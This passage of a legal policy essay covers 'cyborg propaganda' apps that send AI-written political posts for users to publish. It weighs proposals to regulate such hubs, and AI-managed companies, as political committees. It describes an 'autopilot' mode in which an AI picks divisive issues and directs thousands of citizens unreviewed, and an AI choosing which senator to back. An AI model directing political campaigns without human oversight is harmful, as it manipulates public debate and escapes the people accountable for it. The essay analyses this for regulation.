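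#### Treating message hubs as political committees

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) is about real people who post messages that AI has written for them. In its opening example, a campaign app sends an instruction about a tax bill to 5,000 phones. Each user receives a different text, written to match their own style, and posts it with two taps. The topic is soon trending, and observers see what looks like spontaneous public anger. Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda".

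Companies already sell much of this technology. One platform, LogiVote, writes unique comments for users to post on their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. According to Kunst and colleagues, the people running such a hub can switch on an "autopilot" mode that has AI find a divisive issue and draft the instructions. If nobody reviewed those instructions, an AI would be directing thousands of citizens.

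Kunst and colleagues propose treating the hubs as political action committees, which would have to disclose who was behind them. This approach would suit an AI law because the duty would depend on what the hub does, so officials wouldn't have to prove who or what chose the message. It would also leave individual users alone. They acknowledge that the users may not be mere puppets, since such tools could help ordinary people organise against richer opponents.

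American law would have to change to fit the proposal. A group generally becomes a federal political committee only if it raises or spends more than $1,000 on elections in a year and its major purpose is electing or defeating candidates. A software company that sells the same tool to shoe brands and campaigns could say its major purpose is selling software. The proposal also wouldn't cover the $200,000 of advertisements, which a company can buy without recruiting anyone.

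Hubs also show a weakness in any rule that relies on human approval. A company that can persuade 5,000 people to post messages with two taps may be able to persuade 1,000 people to act as treasurers.

### The case against any restriction

Opponents could argue that even a small error in the definition would mostly affect AI-assisted companies, which have done nothing wrong. They could add that no state can yet point to an AI-directed entity that has tried to swing an election, and that Minnesota's law on foreign shareholders failed in court partly because the state lacked similar evidence.

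Even a well-written law might discourage lawful speech. A restaurant owner might ask a chatbot whether a proposed parking ban would hurt her trade, and then spend $600 on leaflets against the councillor behind it. She chose the councillor herself, so the law wouldn't forbid the leaflets. But she might not know that, and an hour with a lawyer could cost as much as the leaflets. Large corporations have lawyers and keep minutes of their decisions, so the law would be hardest on small firms, which also have the most to gain from software that does the work of a political department.

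Existing law applies to AI-managed companies. They may not give money to federal candidates, coordinate their independent spending with a campaign, pass on foreign money or defame a senator, and their advertisements need the same disclaimers as anyone else's. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work Arbel and colleagues cite, argue that technical and commercial systems already restrain AI agents considerably, and that responsibility should stay with the people and firms that use them. On this view, an owner who chooses an AI should answer for it, and election law needs no new category.

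That argument is strong if the owner gave the AI political instructions but weaker if the owner gave none, because criminal penalties may not reach an owner who never looked at what the AI was doing. An entity may also have no owner to hold responsible.

The lack of known cases is a better argument against a ban than against a requirement to name a treasurer. Without a record of who decided, officials would have difficulty learning that an AI had chosen which senator to support, which may be part of the reason no cases are known. But every company that spends on elections, including the thousands that have never let an AI decide anything, would have to name a treasurer and keep a dated note of what the treasurer chose.
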